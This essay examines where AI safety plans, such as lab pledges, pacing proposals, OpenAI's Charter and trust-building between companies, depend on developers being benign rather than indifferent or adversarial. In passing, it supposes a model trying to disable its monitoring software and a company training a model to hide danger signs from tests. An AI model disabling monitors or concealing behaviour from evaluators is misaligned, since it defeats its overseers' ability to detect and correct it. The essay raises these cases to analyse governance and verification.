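# The assumption of shared good intentions in AI safety strategy

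## What does it mean for a plan to assume good intentions?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, including when people lose control of them. Much of its strategy concerns which companies build the most capable systems, how fast they go, and what they do when a system starts to look dangerous. Many plans depend on those companies, and the governments that oversee them, wanting roughly the same safe outcome and acting on that wish. Some plans state this assumption openly, but others leave it unstated because the step that relies on goodwill looks like ordinary procedure.

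An invented example makes such steps easier to spot. Companies A, B and C are frontier developers, which means they train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. They sign a joint public pledge that if any of them catches one of its models trying to switch off the software that monitors it, that company will tell the other two, and all three will stop training stronger models until they understand what happened. This is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that the law neither requires nor enforces. If the three also wrote rules for their industry and enforced those rules themselves, that would be self-regulation.

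The pledge works only if each company tests seriously for the danger sign and interprets ambiguous results honestly, since what looks like an attempt to disable the monitor might be a bug. A company that finds the sign has to tell its rivals and then stop, perhaps for months, while it loses customers and cannot see whether the other two have stopped.

Real proposals come close to this. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested a mechanism, which Kaplan (2026) described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Each lab would adopt "common limits" and commit not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor its models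 had reached a set milestone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Altman and Brockman left open where the first limit should sit, who would check, and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The proposal is early and someone may yet settle these questions, but until then it depends on the labs' goodwill.

### Three kinds of party, three premises

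A *benign* actor wants the safe outcome for its own sake and will make some sacrifices for it, though it may still misjudge. An *indifferent* actor pursues its own profit, power or security, and considers harm to others only when that harm also affects it. An *adversarial* actor gains from breaking, faking or exploiting the plan, and works to do so. Indifferent actors tend to become free riders, benefiting from others' restraint without restraining themselves. They exploit gaps already in the rules, while adversarial actors also try to create new ones.

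These labels describe a party's stance towards a particular plan, not its character. A company can move from one label to another as the stakes rise.

People who expect a pledge like this one to hold often reason that everyone involved wants AI to go well. This reasoning combines three premises: the parties share a goal, they share beliefs about the danger, and they will comply even when it means giving something up. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

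Parties with the same goal can disagree about the facts. In 2023 some people were already calling for a pause in AI development. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he thought the idea made little sense then, because models were too weak to teach anyone much about the risks of stronger ones. By September 2026 he was arguing for a slowdown himself. By his account, his view of the technology had changed but his aims had not. If he and someone who favoured a pause had signed a pledge in 2023, they would have shared a goal but agreed very little about when to stop.

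Parties can also agree on the goal and the danger but be unwilling to make the sacrifices that safety requires. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". It also argues that labs need shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind. The pause is some evidence that OpenAI will accept losses for safety, but its argument for shared rules suggests that this willingness has a limit. That is consistent with the definition of a benign actor, which accepts only *some* losses.

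A company can also comply without sharing the goal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, this would work even on a company that cares only about hiring.

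A benign party shares the plan's goal and will make some of the sacrifices that compliance requires, but its good intentions don't guarantee anything about its beliefs. A *goodwill premise* is a step in a plan that is true only if a named party is benign.

### The replacement test

A reader can find where a plan assumes good intentions by replacing one benign party with an indifferent one and following the plan's steps until something fails. The reader can then repeat the test with an adversarial party.

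Suppose company C is indifferent. A thorough search for the danger sign costs money and may oblige C to stop work, so C runs the lightest test that fits the wording of the pledge. If the sign turns up anyway, C compares what it would lose by stopping with what it would lose by going on, counting only the damage to itself. It might still stop, because a large enough catastrophe would ruin C along with everyone else. Whether that prospect is enough depends on the game between the developers.

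If C is adversarial, it may test carefully to find out what it has, then report a clean result whatever it finds. Or it may train the model not to show the sign during tests. When A finds the sign in its own model and stops in good faith, B stops too, and C can continue for months without competition from either. This may well be worse than having no pledge, because the only developer still working is the one least concerned about the danger.

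An indifferent C and an adversarial C require different repairs to the plan. A fine, a lost contract or pressure from an insurer can change how an indifferent C behaves, provided somebody notices what it did. Penalties achieve little against an adversarial C without *verification*, a way for A and B to check C's conduct without taking its word.

Amodei's proposal of September 2026 partly does this. He contrasts a commercial "race to the bottom", in which companies develop AI as fast as possible, with what he calls pacing the frontier, which means holding capabilities back so that safety work can keep up. He says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei regards this step as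 the key to verifying any pacing commitment. Next, companies in democratic countries coordinate with each other, and then governments coordinate worldwide.

A false report would be much harder to make if evaluators of that kind were inside C, but C first has to let them in. Anthropic made the commitment unilaterally and called on governments to require it of the other companies, which is the right request if some of those companies are not benign. In the November essay, Amodei writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Relying on developers to be willing assumes that they have good intentions. If they are required to hold a model back, the question becomes whether whoever imposes the requirement has good intentions.

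In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises the same issue. He grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow.

The test shows which step fails if C is indifferent or adversarial, but not how likely C is to be either. A pledge might be the right plan for three benign companies, and there is evidence that treating people as untrustworthy can backfire. When a plan fails the test, the sensible next step is to find out who the parties are.

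### Hume's knaves and Rawls's just citizens

Political philosophers debated how much virtue a set of rules should assume long before anyone worried about AI. In his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*, Hume took up what he said was already a maxim among political writers, that whoever designs a constitution should suppose every man "a knave" motivated only by private interest. The designer then arranges offices and checks so that this interest leads the knave to serve the public anyway. Without such checks, citizens can rely only on their rulers' good will, which Hume considered "no security at all". Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the maxim, as the National Constitution Center notes.

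Hume did not believe that people really are knaves, and he found it "somewhat strange" that a maxim could be true in politics and false in fact. His explanation was that people are more honest in private than in public life. Concern for honour restrains a man acting alone, but he loses most of that restraint in a group, because his own side will approve of whatever serves it and he soon learns to despise the complaints of opponents. Majority voting makes this worse, because even if self-interest moves only the majority, the whole assembly behaves as if it had no public-spirited members. A company full of people who sincerely worry about AI could, for the same reasons, end up acting like one whose staff don't care.

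Hume's knave is selfish rather than malicious, so he is closest to the indifferent actor. A constitution that withstands him may still fail against someone who sets out to wreck it. Hume's main example also depends a little on virtue. He argued that the House of Commons had enough power to take over the rest of the British government, but refrained because the Crown could hand out so many offices that doing so would have gone against most members' interests. Yet Hume wrote that the Crown's influence prevailed in the House only "when assisted by the honest and disinterested part" of it.

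In *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971), the American political philosopher John Rawls (1999, revised edition) asks which principles would regulate a perfectly just society. He assumes *strict compliance*: "Everyone is presumed to act justly and to do his part". He leaves the question of how to deal with people who do not comply, through punishment, just war or civil disobedience, to what he calls partial compliance theory. He concedes that those problems are pressing and urgent, but he postpones them because he sees no other basis for understanding them systematically, since judging a response to injustice requires an account of what justice would require.

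The assumption also has a role within Rawls's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position*, it helps protect the integrity of the agreement, because the people choosing the principles can count on one another not to renege and so do not agree in vain. It also reflects Rawls's view that moral principles must hold for everyone, which rules out a principle that makes sense only while others follow different ones.

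Amartya Sen found the assumption unnecessary for dealing with actual injustice, Gerald Gaus and David Schmidtz found it unrealistic about the kind of people there are, and Charles Mills argued that it distracts from racial injustice. May (2021), in *Why Strict Compliance?*, defends it in a way that fits the three-company pledge fairly well. May argues that people in a genuinely cooperative scheme have standing to demand that the others keep its rules, and that working out what A is entitled to demand of C requires knowing what the rules would require if everybody kept them. May grants that an argument for a particular speed limit or workplace safety rule should not presume that everyone will obey it.

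On this reading, Hume and Rawls are mostly answering different questions. Rawls assumes strict compliance to work out what the rules should require of people, while Hume uses the knave maxim to check whether the rules will work given how people actually behave. A, B and C can reasonably draft their pledge as though all three will keep it, but they would be wrong to treat that assumption as a forecast. Rawls did not treat it as one. His reasonable citizens honour the rules even at some sacrifice, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* puts it, "given the assurance that others will also do so". The pledge as written does not give A, B and C that assurance.

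### Ten well-meaning actors

Suppose ten actors all have good intentions, and each can take a step that would in fact do harm, such as training past a danger sign. Each decides independently and has a 5% chance of wrongly judging the step worthwhile. It takes only one actor going ahead to cause the harm. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 40%. With three actors, as in the pledge, it is about 14%. In general, if N actors each err with probability p, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

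*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave this effect its name. In its model, each actor's estimate of an initiative's value is the true value plus a random error, and each actor goes ahead if its own estimate is positive. No actor is selfish, and the errors are not biased in either direction. But the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high, much as the winning bidder at an auction tends to overpay. If the true value is one standard deviation of error below zero, the chance that at least one of four actors mistakenly launches the initiative is about one half. The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any single actor can block a good initiative.

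The 40% figure depends on the ten errors being independent. If all ten actors rely on the same flawed test and go wrong together, the chance that anyone acts drops back to 5%, though in that event all ten act at once. Frontier developers read much the same research, so their errors probably overlap a good deal, which would put the true figure between 5% and 40%. Selection may raise it. In discussing who should get a vote on such decisions, Bostrom and colleagues observe that those who judged a project to be a bad idea may never have developed the means to carry it out. Companies at the AI frontier are there because their founders thought building was worthwhile, so a 5% chance of error could be too low for each of them.

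Their remedy is a principle of conformity, under which an actor who could move alone, and who cares about the common good, should make itself less likely to act alone. It can pool evidence with the others, defer to a law or a vote, or raise its own threshold for acting. In one version of the model, the best threshold rises from zero for a lone actor to 0.54 for two and 1 for four, again in standard deviations of error. The paper's example of deference is the moratorium on recombinant DNA research (splicing together genetic material from different sources) that a large group of American microbiologists agreed to in mid-1974. It held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines for going ahead.

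Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly favour their principle. Mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably have kept the Pentagon Papers secret had he deferred to his peers. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful defiance may be more memorable than failed defiance, and that strong habits of deference may have offset the curse in the past. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes up their admission about history.

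The principle is addressed only to actors who already care about the common good, which limits its use in a plan among AI developers. In one of the paper's examples, five nations can each carry out a geoengineering project that would affect the whole world. Four agree to hold a majority vote and abide by the result. The fifth wants a vote too, but intends to go ahead whatever the outcome. The paper suggests that the other four might fairly exclude it from the vote, which could also encourage nations to defer in future, though this would not stop the fifth from carrying out the project.

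## Where did AI safety's idea of a common purpose come from?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was one of the first people to argue at length that superhuman AI could kill everyone. He called the kind worth building "Friendly AI". In *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) quotes Yudkowsky recalling a "vague sense of assumed common purpose" that he had to fight for "every time some wise fool sniffed and said 'Friendly to who?'"

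Yudkowsky called this understanding "a fragile equilibrium" and held Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, at least a little responsible for breaking it. He admitted that someone with much less money might have broken it anyway, and that it may have had no practical value either before or after it broke.

### Why people avoided the question

People brushed the question aside partly because the answer seemed not to matter. If nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI do what its builder intends, then Google's AI, the Chinese government's AI and a charity's AI all kill everyone, including their builders.

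The other reason was that discussion might provoke conflict. According to Critch, influential thinkers in the rationality community, a loose network around the web forum LessWrong, deliberately avoided talking about competition over AI. They feared that businesses and heads of state would worry about whose values the technology would serve and go to war over it, "ideologically or physically". Critch sometimes kept quiet for the same reason. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, accounted for a significant share of public discussion of AI's future, so its members had some cause to think their words mattered.

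The first reason is a claim about AI, so its truth doesn't depend on what people say. The second works only while people stay quiet, so it offers little protection once a party asks about its share. One commenter on Critch's post thought the silence had always been a serious error, because competition was "blindingly obvious in 1995".

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. One of its aims, which another commenter quotes, was to "avoid creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic", meaning the process the AI starts from. If every builder would start the same process, nobody has much reason to care who builds first. But this assumes goodwill, because the builder still has to choose that process over one that favours the builder.

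### Dr. Good, Dr. Amoral and OpenAI

When OpenAI launched, its founders promised to make their work available to everyone. The journalist Steven Levy asked whether this would empower Dr. Evil. Sam Altman answered that most people are good, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor. The blogger Scott Alexander disagreed in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). If Dr. Evil proved able to control a superintelligence, he wrote, the correct response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because any human control was more than people had a right to expect.

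Alexander preferred to think about a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't worry about safety and wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests is faster. Alexander had hoped that the smartest researchers would understand the stakes and all join Dr. Good. Open publication undermines that hope because Dr. Amoral can download Dr. Good's work and switch it on. The most careless person in the world then determines how soon the AI is switched on, much as the most optimistic person determines whether a group acts in the unilateralist's curse.

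Alexander dismisses the worry about Dr. Evil, but he concedes that it would be real if an AI could overtake the US military very quickly and still behave as its owner wished. Who controls AI matters once someone can control it. Progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, therefore makes the question of control more pressing.

OpenAI's founders knew the argument about carelessness. In an early internal email that the software developer Simon Willison reproduces, co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned that open-sourcing everything would help "someone unscrupulous" with enough hardware build an unsafe AI. But Musk also feared a particular rival. Robertson (2026), reporting from a trial where Musk testified, writes that he told the jury OpenAI exists because Larry Page of Google called him a "species-ist". Musk said Page did not care enough about the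 danger. In an interview the same year, Musk described OpenAI as a counterweight to Google's near-monopoly and said that founding it had unintentionally helped accelerate AI. By his own account, he started a competitor because he took the danger seriously.

It is hard to say whether he destroyed anything. In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion from 2021, people argued over whether a "nascent spirit of cooperation" had existed before OpenAI and would have lasted. One participant who blamed OpenAI pointed out that it turned one leading lab into two, which are harder to coordinate, and that its publications drew in more competitors. The same participant conceded that more labs would probably have appeared eventually. Sceptics thought the race was already out of control and that nobody even knew who all the competitors were. One expected cooperation on AI to be much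 harder than on nuclear weapons or carbon emissions, because AI needed so little capital and promised such a large advantage.

We can't know whether the common purpose would have lasted through the 2010s if OpenAI had not been founded. But if one rich man's distrust of one company could end it, it was too fragile to base a plan on.

### Mistake theory and conflict theory

Alexander later described two attitudes to politics that help to explain this dispute. *Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018) develops a distinction one of his readers had drawn between *mistake theorists* and *conflict theorists*. In his account, mistake theorists treat politics like medicine, with society as the patient and everybody in the room as a doctor. They argue about the diagnosis because some of them have it wrong. Conflict theorists treat politics as war between groups with different interests. Mistake theorists see debate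 as how people find the right treatment, while conflict theorists see it more like an employee asking the boss for a raise, where the outcome depends mostly on each side's power.

He also separates easy from hard versions of each. Suppose the head of an AI company keeps training stronger models despite warnings. An easy mistake theorist thinks the executive has missed something obvious, while a hard one thinks the evidence is difficult to read. An easy conflict theorist thinks he is a villain, while a hard one thinks he has a comprehensible view of what the future should contain that differs from his critics' view.

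The hard versions are a bigger problem for a plan that relies on common purpose. Well-meaning people facing a hard question may not agree until it is too late to act on the answer, and a clash of worldviews can persist no matter how much anyone explains. Alexander called his own blog "Hard Mistake Theory Central" and still thought mistake theory the more useful view in general. But he had become less sure of it, and he found the idea that everyone in government is a good person who only needs the right facts "less plausible these days".

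### Leake's case that everyone loses together

Tamsin Leake, co-founder of the alignment research group Orthogonal, gave what may be the purest mistake-theory account of AI risk in late 2023, arguing that "we're all in this together". Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost everything about the future depends on which engineering problem somebody solves first. If it is how to build a superintelligent AI, everyone dies. If it is how to build an aligned one, everyone gets utopia.
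2. The people who are making the first outcome likelier are not trying to kill anyone. They are confused, and think they are making the second likelier.
3. Power and money make no difference to what a person gets. The head of OpenAI dies with everyone else if alignment comes too late, and gets no shinier a utopia if it comes in time.
4. Different builders would produce different utopias, but the differences are small next to the loss of having no utopia at all.
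5. Changing course would therefore serve the builders' own interests, and the task is to explain this to them rather than to defeat them.

The argument depends very little on kindness, because an indifferent actor who accepted the first four premises would have as much reason to stop as a benign one. It depends on whether those premises are true and whether the people in charge can come to believe them.

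One reader disputed the second premise, writing that many people doing this research are not trying to understand the risk and often deliberately avoid understanding it, because they have motives for staying ignorant. Someone else answered that this is still a kind of mistake. In a sense it is, since a person who ignores the danger dies of it too, but that doesn't make the mistake any easier to correct, because an explanation works best on someone who wants to know. The first reader also named an exception, Larry Page, who according to Musk wants AI to take the world from humanity. Musk is a rival of Google's and not the best witness to Page's views, though another reader recalled that the physicist Max Tegmark, who was present, had confirmed the story.

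Another objection can be made without questioning anyone's beliefs. A single engineer or customer barely changes the chance of catastrophe but benefits from the salary or the convenience, so each can carry on and hope the others stop. Leake replied that almost nobody who understood the choice would make it that way, and that people who plead self-interest are mostly finding excuses not to think. She may be right about a chief executive, whose decisions visibly matter, but her claim is harder to believe of the thousands of people whose decisions matter only in total.

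In other comments, Leake says she thinks, though she is not sure, that telling the public how powerful AI is does more harm than good. Her reasoning is that some people will be frightened but others will decide to build it, and one sufficiently strong builder is enough to kill everyone. She also grants that some people who are very concerned about suffering might consider building an unaligned AI on purpose, to prevent a future in which an AI keeps people alive to suffer. She argues against doing this, but anyone who did it would be an adversarial actor who fully understood the danger.

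### Critch and Christiano on thinking about power

By 2021 Critch believed that the old silence no longer served its purpose, because avoiding the subject on LessWrong would not merge OpenAI with DeepMind, Google's AI lab, or make the US and Chinese governments retract their statements about AI's importance. He accused the rationality community, and the overlapping effective altruism movement, of a systematic bias against thinking about power and of especially neglecting situations in which many AI systems serve many different people.

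Critch listed a defensive reflex among the causes, along with deliberate avoidance. When he raised the threat of extinction with fellow graduate students between about 2010 and 2013, they tended to ask who would get to decide how safe AI should be, and the conversation moved away from extinction. So he learned to resist such questions. From 2015 he began to think they mattered, and then he met the same resistance in others.

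Critch also blames the influence of Yudkowsky's essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, which highly rated LessWrong posts often cite. Yudkowsky opens by warning that people "go funny in the head" when they talk about politics, though he does not tell readers to avoid the subject. Critch suspects that readers who doubted themselves stayed away and never learned to think about politics clearly. MIRI's 2015 technical agenda started from the simplest case, a single AI serving a single party. Critch thinks MIRI's friends defended this framing too hard because prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng were then dismissing the whole subject, comparing it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He adds that people tend not to accept that a problem is real until someone can tell them what a solution would look like.

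Critch fairly labels much of this as personal experience or speculation. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied in the comments that Critch had conflated studying how conflict works, and how it stops people from getting things they all want, with working out how to shift the balance of power and acting on it. Christiano thought the community did a lot of the first and avoided the second. He estimated that under 2% of the work at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine learning conference, dealt with several AIs interacting, compared with 10 to 20% of the community's own work. He had himself decided to look for ways to benefit everyone, especially by reducing the chance of outcomes in which nobody gets what they want.

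Critch replied that the community was weak at both. He suggested that its members fear manipulation, so they recoil from people who act to shift power, and then from thinking about power at all. He also rejected the comparison with ordinary AI researchers. He argued that the people most skilled at shifting the balance of power will shape the future, and he thought the community mostly looked down on those skills. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, has argued that the safety community itself seeks power. Christiano allowed that a dislike of doing politics might spread to studying it, but he thought Critch had not shown that it did.

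Critch's complaint is about how well the community thinks about conflict, which neither he nor Christiano measured. Christiano's figures are about how much it does so. Critch's point is stronger when a plan may face an adversary. Game theory can largely predict what an indifferent company will do with a loophole, but predicting what an adversary will do requires thinking like somebody who is good at gaining power, and people who find that distasteful will probably do it badly.

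The opposite bias also exists. Another commenter under Critch's post suggested that both theories can be emotional defences, mistake theory against accepting that some people cannot be reasoned with, and conflict theory against accepting that people who hurt us often have understandable reasons.

### Carlsmith on uniting against a common threat

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), has some sympathy with people who refuse to discuss whom an AI should be aligned with. They see that discussion as fighting over a "poisoned banana". He agrees that the question is divisive, may spur a race, and won't matter if everyone dies. He compares the situation to *Game of Thrones*, in which Queen Cersei stays behind to secure her throne while an army of the dead marches on the living, and writes that nobody should be like Cersei if the threat is real.

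Carlsmith asks the question anyway. Casting AIs as the army of the dead takes for granted much of what critics such as the economist Robin Hanson dispute. Yudkowsky's own theory also raises a problem. He holds that value is fragile, so an AI that optimised the whole universe for goals slightly different from human ones would leave almost nothing of worth. Carlsmith points out that people also differ from one another. Some of his friends would endorse a future of perfect experiences inside a simulation, which Yudkowsky regards as close to worthless. Anyone who thinks small differences are fatal in an AI needs to explain why they would be harmless in a person with the same power to optimise.

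This casts doubt on Leake's fourth premise, that the differences between the available utopias hardly matter. A defender can say that people would converge on similar values if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Leake proposes choosing a person or small group who wants everyone's values satisfied, then having the AI work out what they would want after long reflection. The problem then becomes finding "someone smart and reasonable" who will stay that way, so the proposal assumes good intentions in whoever ends up with more power than anyone has ever had.

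Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than a misaligned AI would. But he argues that people have never relied on identical values to live together. They rely partly on checks and balances, so nobody has to find out what a neighbour would do as dictator. He doesn't think spreading power among many AIs is enough, because people who want a good future still need enough power to protect it.

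### Where the common interest runs out

Almost nobody gains from extinction, so selfish parties have a reason to stop as well as kind ones. This part of the common-purpose argument is sound, but it is strongest for people who think extinction is nearly certain. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are among them. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, notes that the public conversation has largely moved on from that fear.

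To see what happens at lower probabilities, suppose a government values the present state of the world at 80, a world in which it controls aligned AI at 100, and extinction at 0. If the chance of extinction is *p*, going ahead alone is worth 100(1 − *p*), which is more than 80 whenever *p* is below 20%. Two governments with these values will therefore make opposite choices if one estimates the risk at 10% and the other at 40%. Governments that agree on the risk can also choose differently, because one that values the present at only 50 would accept any risk below 50%.

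Fear of a rival changes the calculation more. Suppose the government expects a rival to build the AI whatever it does, and values a world under the rival's control at 20. Staying out is then worth 20(1 − *p*). Entering the race with an even chance of winning is worth 60(1 − *p*), which is higher whenever *p* is less than 1. Even if entering made the race more dangerous, the government would still enter unless doing so cut the chance of survival by more than two-thirds. It could therefore believe everything Yudkowsky says about the danger, short of certain doom, and still race. To change its mind, somebody would have to show it that the rival will stop too.

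For this reason, a common interest in survival is a much better basis for an agreement not to build AI than for a joint project to build it. One of Leake's critics agreed that everybody could cooperate on a ban but doubted that they could cooperate on an AI meant to bring about utopia, since one group's utopia may be another's hell. Better alignment would not settle that disagreement. *Alignment is not all you need* argues that even if people solved alignment, prevented common misuse and coordinated worldwide, a "power distribution problem" would remain, because whoever controlled the AI systems would control most of the world's productive capacity.

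In July 2026, Musk himself proposed that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, and that they police themselves, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models* (2026). Regular calls might narrow their disagreements about the danger, but a company that fears its competitors would still want a way to check what they do between calls.

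## Which AI safety plans need goodwill, and at which step?

Musk's proposal would only require rivals to talk honestly every few weeks. Most safety plans require much more of someone, such as giving up a lead, helping a competitor win, or stopping at a limit that outsiders cannot check. The five plans below all assume goodwill, but at different steps and from different parties.

### Getting ahead, then slowing down

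Scott Alexander once hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good, who would then finish first. A modern version of that hope has four steps:

1. A careful developer builds more capable models than anyone else and works out roughly how far ahead it is.
2. When its models become dangerous, it slows down and moves people and computing power into safety work.
3. It finishes that work before a rival catches up.
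4. It uses its position, which by then may be extremely powerful, in everyone's interest.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gives such a company a lead of two to nine months. How long a lead lasts depends on how much the leader slows down. A company that stops completely uses up a six-month lead in six months, while one that works at half its rival's pace keeps the lead for a year. In general, a lead of L months lasts L/(1 − f) months when the leader works at a fraction f of the rival's pace. The rival catches up either way, so the leader must finish the safety work by then or make it easy for the rival to adopt.

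The plan mainly relies on goodwill to make the leader slow down at all. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei on the "trillions of dollars per year" that companies can make from AI, which he calls a trap because the prize makes restraint so difficult. People usually justify trying to get ahead by saying that somebody less careful will otherwise get there first. The same argument applies once the careful company is ahead, so it also supports carrying on. According to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team in September 2026, wrote that many safety researchers feel caught in this way, because less conscientious people will take their place if their companies stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, expects developers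 to show some caution but rarely to "burn the lead" in full.

An indifferent leader might still slow down if it were far enough ahead. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) cites research on races with no finish line, in which a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. A company two years ahead can take care with little risk of being overtaken, but one only two months ahead could lose first place by doing so. An indifferent leader will therefore probably slow down least when the race is closest.

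An adversarial leader would be hard to spot because it would publish safety research and recruit people worried about AI, just as a benign leader would, since both help it get ahead. It would reveal itself only when nobody could stop it. The plan therefore needs the leader to stay benign for years, through changes of management and investors, and for as long as it holds power afterwards. A rival can also wreck the plan by copying the leader's model. Willison notes that Amodei has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. If a rival can copy the leader's best model in a month, the leader's advantage lasts only that long.

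Amodei, whose company is at or near the front of the race, does not think companies can carry out this plan alone. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted by Lockwood, he writes that the race will make it harder and harder to focus on the danger of AI systems acting on their own, and that legislation is the only solution he sees. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says he worries that it isn't safe to fully trust either governments or companies with AI. He wants qualified third parties to test the largest models for four risks, and the government to be able to block a model that fails.

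The same essay applies the plan to countries. Democracies would share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries, and make their coalition attractive enough that other states eventually join on its terms. The plan then depends on the coalition's governments using their lead well. Amodei would require members to reject AI-powered repression, but a member that later became repressive would be difficult to expel because it would have the most powerful AI in the world.

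### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years as a typical trigger.

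For the OpenAI Charter's pledge to assist a rival to work, OpenAI has to learn that the rival is close, conclude that it deserves help, stop its own attempt, and hand over staff, computing power or research. The Charter named nobody except OpenAI to judge whether a project was value-aligned. So OpenAI has to be benign for only a couple of years, but those are the years when winning is worth the most. The rival has to be benign for much longer, because it ends up with both companies' work.

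An indifferent OpenAI could avoid stopping without breaking the promise, by finding fault with every rival's values or safety. Outsiders could not easily show that it was insincere, because a benign OpenAI might find the same faults. Musk helped found the company because he distrusted Larry Page. Amodei later left it, and told Emily Chang of Bloomberg in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that distrust and dishonesty were among his reasons. If colleagues disagreed over who was trustworthy, rival companies with less information are unlikely to do better. If every frontier developer adopted the clause and sincerely believed that it was the most careful, none would ever stop.

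An adversarial rival would work hard to look value-aligned. If it succeeded, OpenAI, a careful competitor, would leave the race and help the rival, which is worse than if OpenAI had promised nothing. If OpenAI were the adversary, it could offer assistance to see inside a rival's systems.

There is still a decent case for the promise. If a rival believed it, that rival would have less reason to hurry, because its closest competitor would stop competing instead of speeding up. But this reassures only a company that expects OpenAI to approve of it. OpenAI could have made the promise much stronger by naming an outside judge and publishing the criteria in advance. Then even an indifferent OpenAI would have had to stop or openly break its word.

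### Cooperation through trust

In a 2019 paper, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argue that competition could push companies to spend too little on safety. They call this a collective action problem, because every company would prefer that all of them took care but none wants to be the only one. They say cooperation is more likely when developers trust one another, gain a lot by cooperating, lose little if others fail to cooperate, gain little by exploiting others' restraint, and all lose heavily if nobody takes care.

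In rough outline, the plan then calls for companies to correct harmful misconceptions about AI development, for instance about how much of a race it is. They would work together on shared research and engineering problems, open more of their work to suitable oversight, and reward those who keep to ethical and safety standards. Trust would grow, and each company would develop AI responsibly because it expected the others to do the same.

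Askell and colleagues openly state that they assume goodwill. They argue that responsible development is a collective action problem if companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society, and they believed many companies did. For their plan to work, most of the leading developers must have that preference and keep it for as long as they compete. That may be indefinitely, since they allow that AI could be a perpetual race to stay ahead.

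Trust may make an indifferent company behave worse. Suppose it earns 10 if it and its rival both take care, and 12 if it cuts corners while the rival takes care. Once it is confident that the rival will take care, it cuts corners to earn 12. If fines or lost customers reduced the 12 to 8, it would take care whenever it expected the rival to, and building trust would be useful. So the four conditions about gains and losses, out of the five, can hold among indifferent companies, and they determine whether trust helps. Whether pacing can be an equilibrium among real developers depends on payoffs like these.

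Even perfect cooperation between companies might not protect everyone. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as the cars' buyers. A company that counts only its own losses has too little reason to protect the pedestrians. If such companies agreed on a common safety standard and all kept to it, the standard could still suit them and leave everyone else exposed.

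Much of the paper assumes that companies are purely profit-driven. Askell and colleagues call this a kind of "worst case scenario" and do not find it plausible. They reason that companies' other motives will rarely push against responsible development. They also warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling, which is a drawback of the replacement test. But a purely profit-driven company is the worst case only if no company is adversarial. A company whose leaders want power for its own sake, or think AI ought to replace humanity, might join the shared research to learn what its rivals know and then show its overseers only what it wanted them to see.

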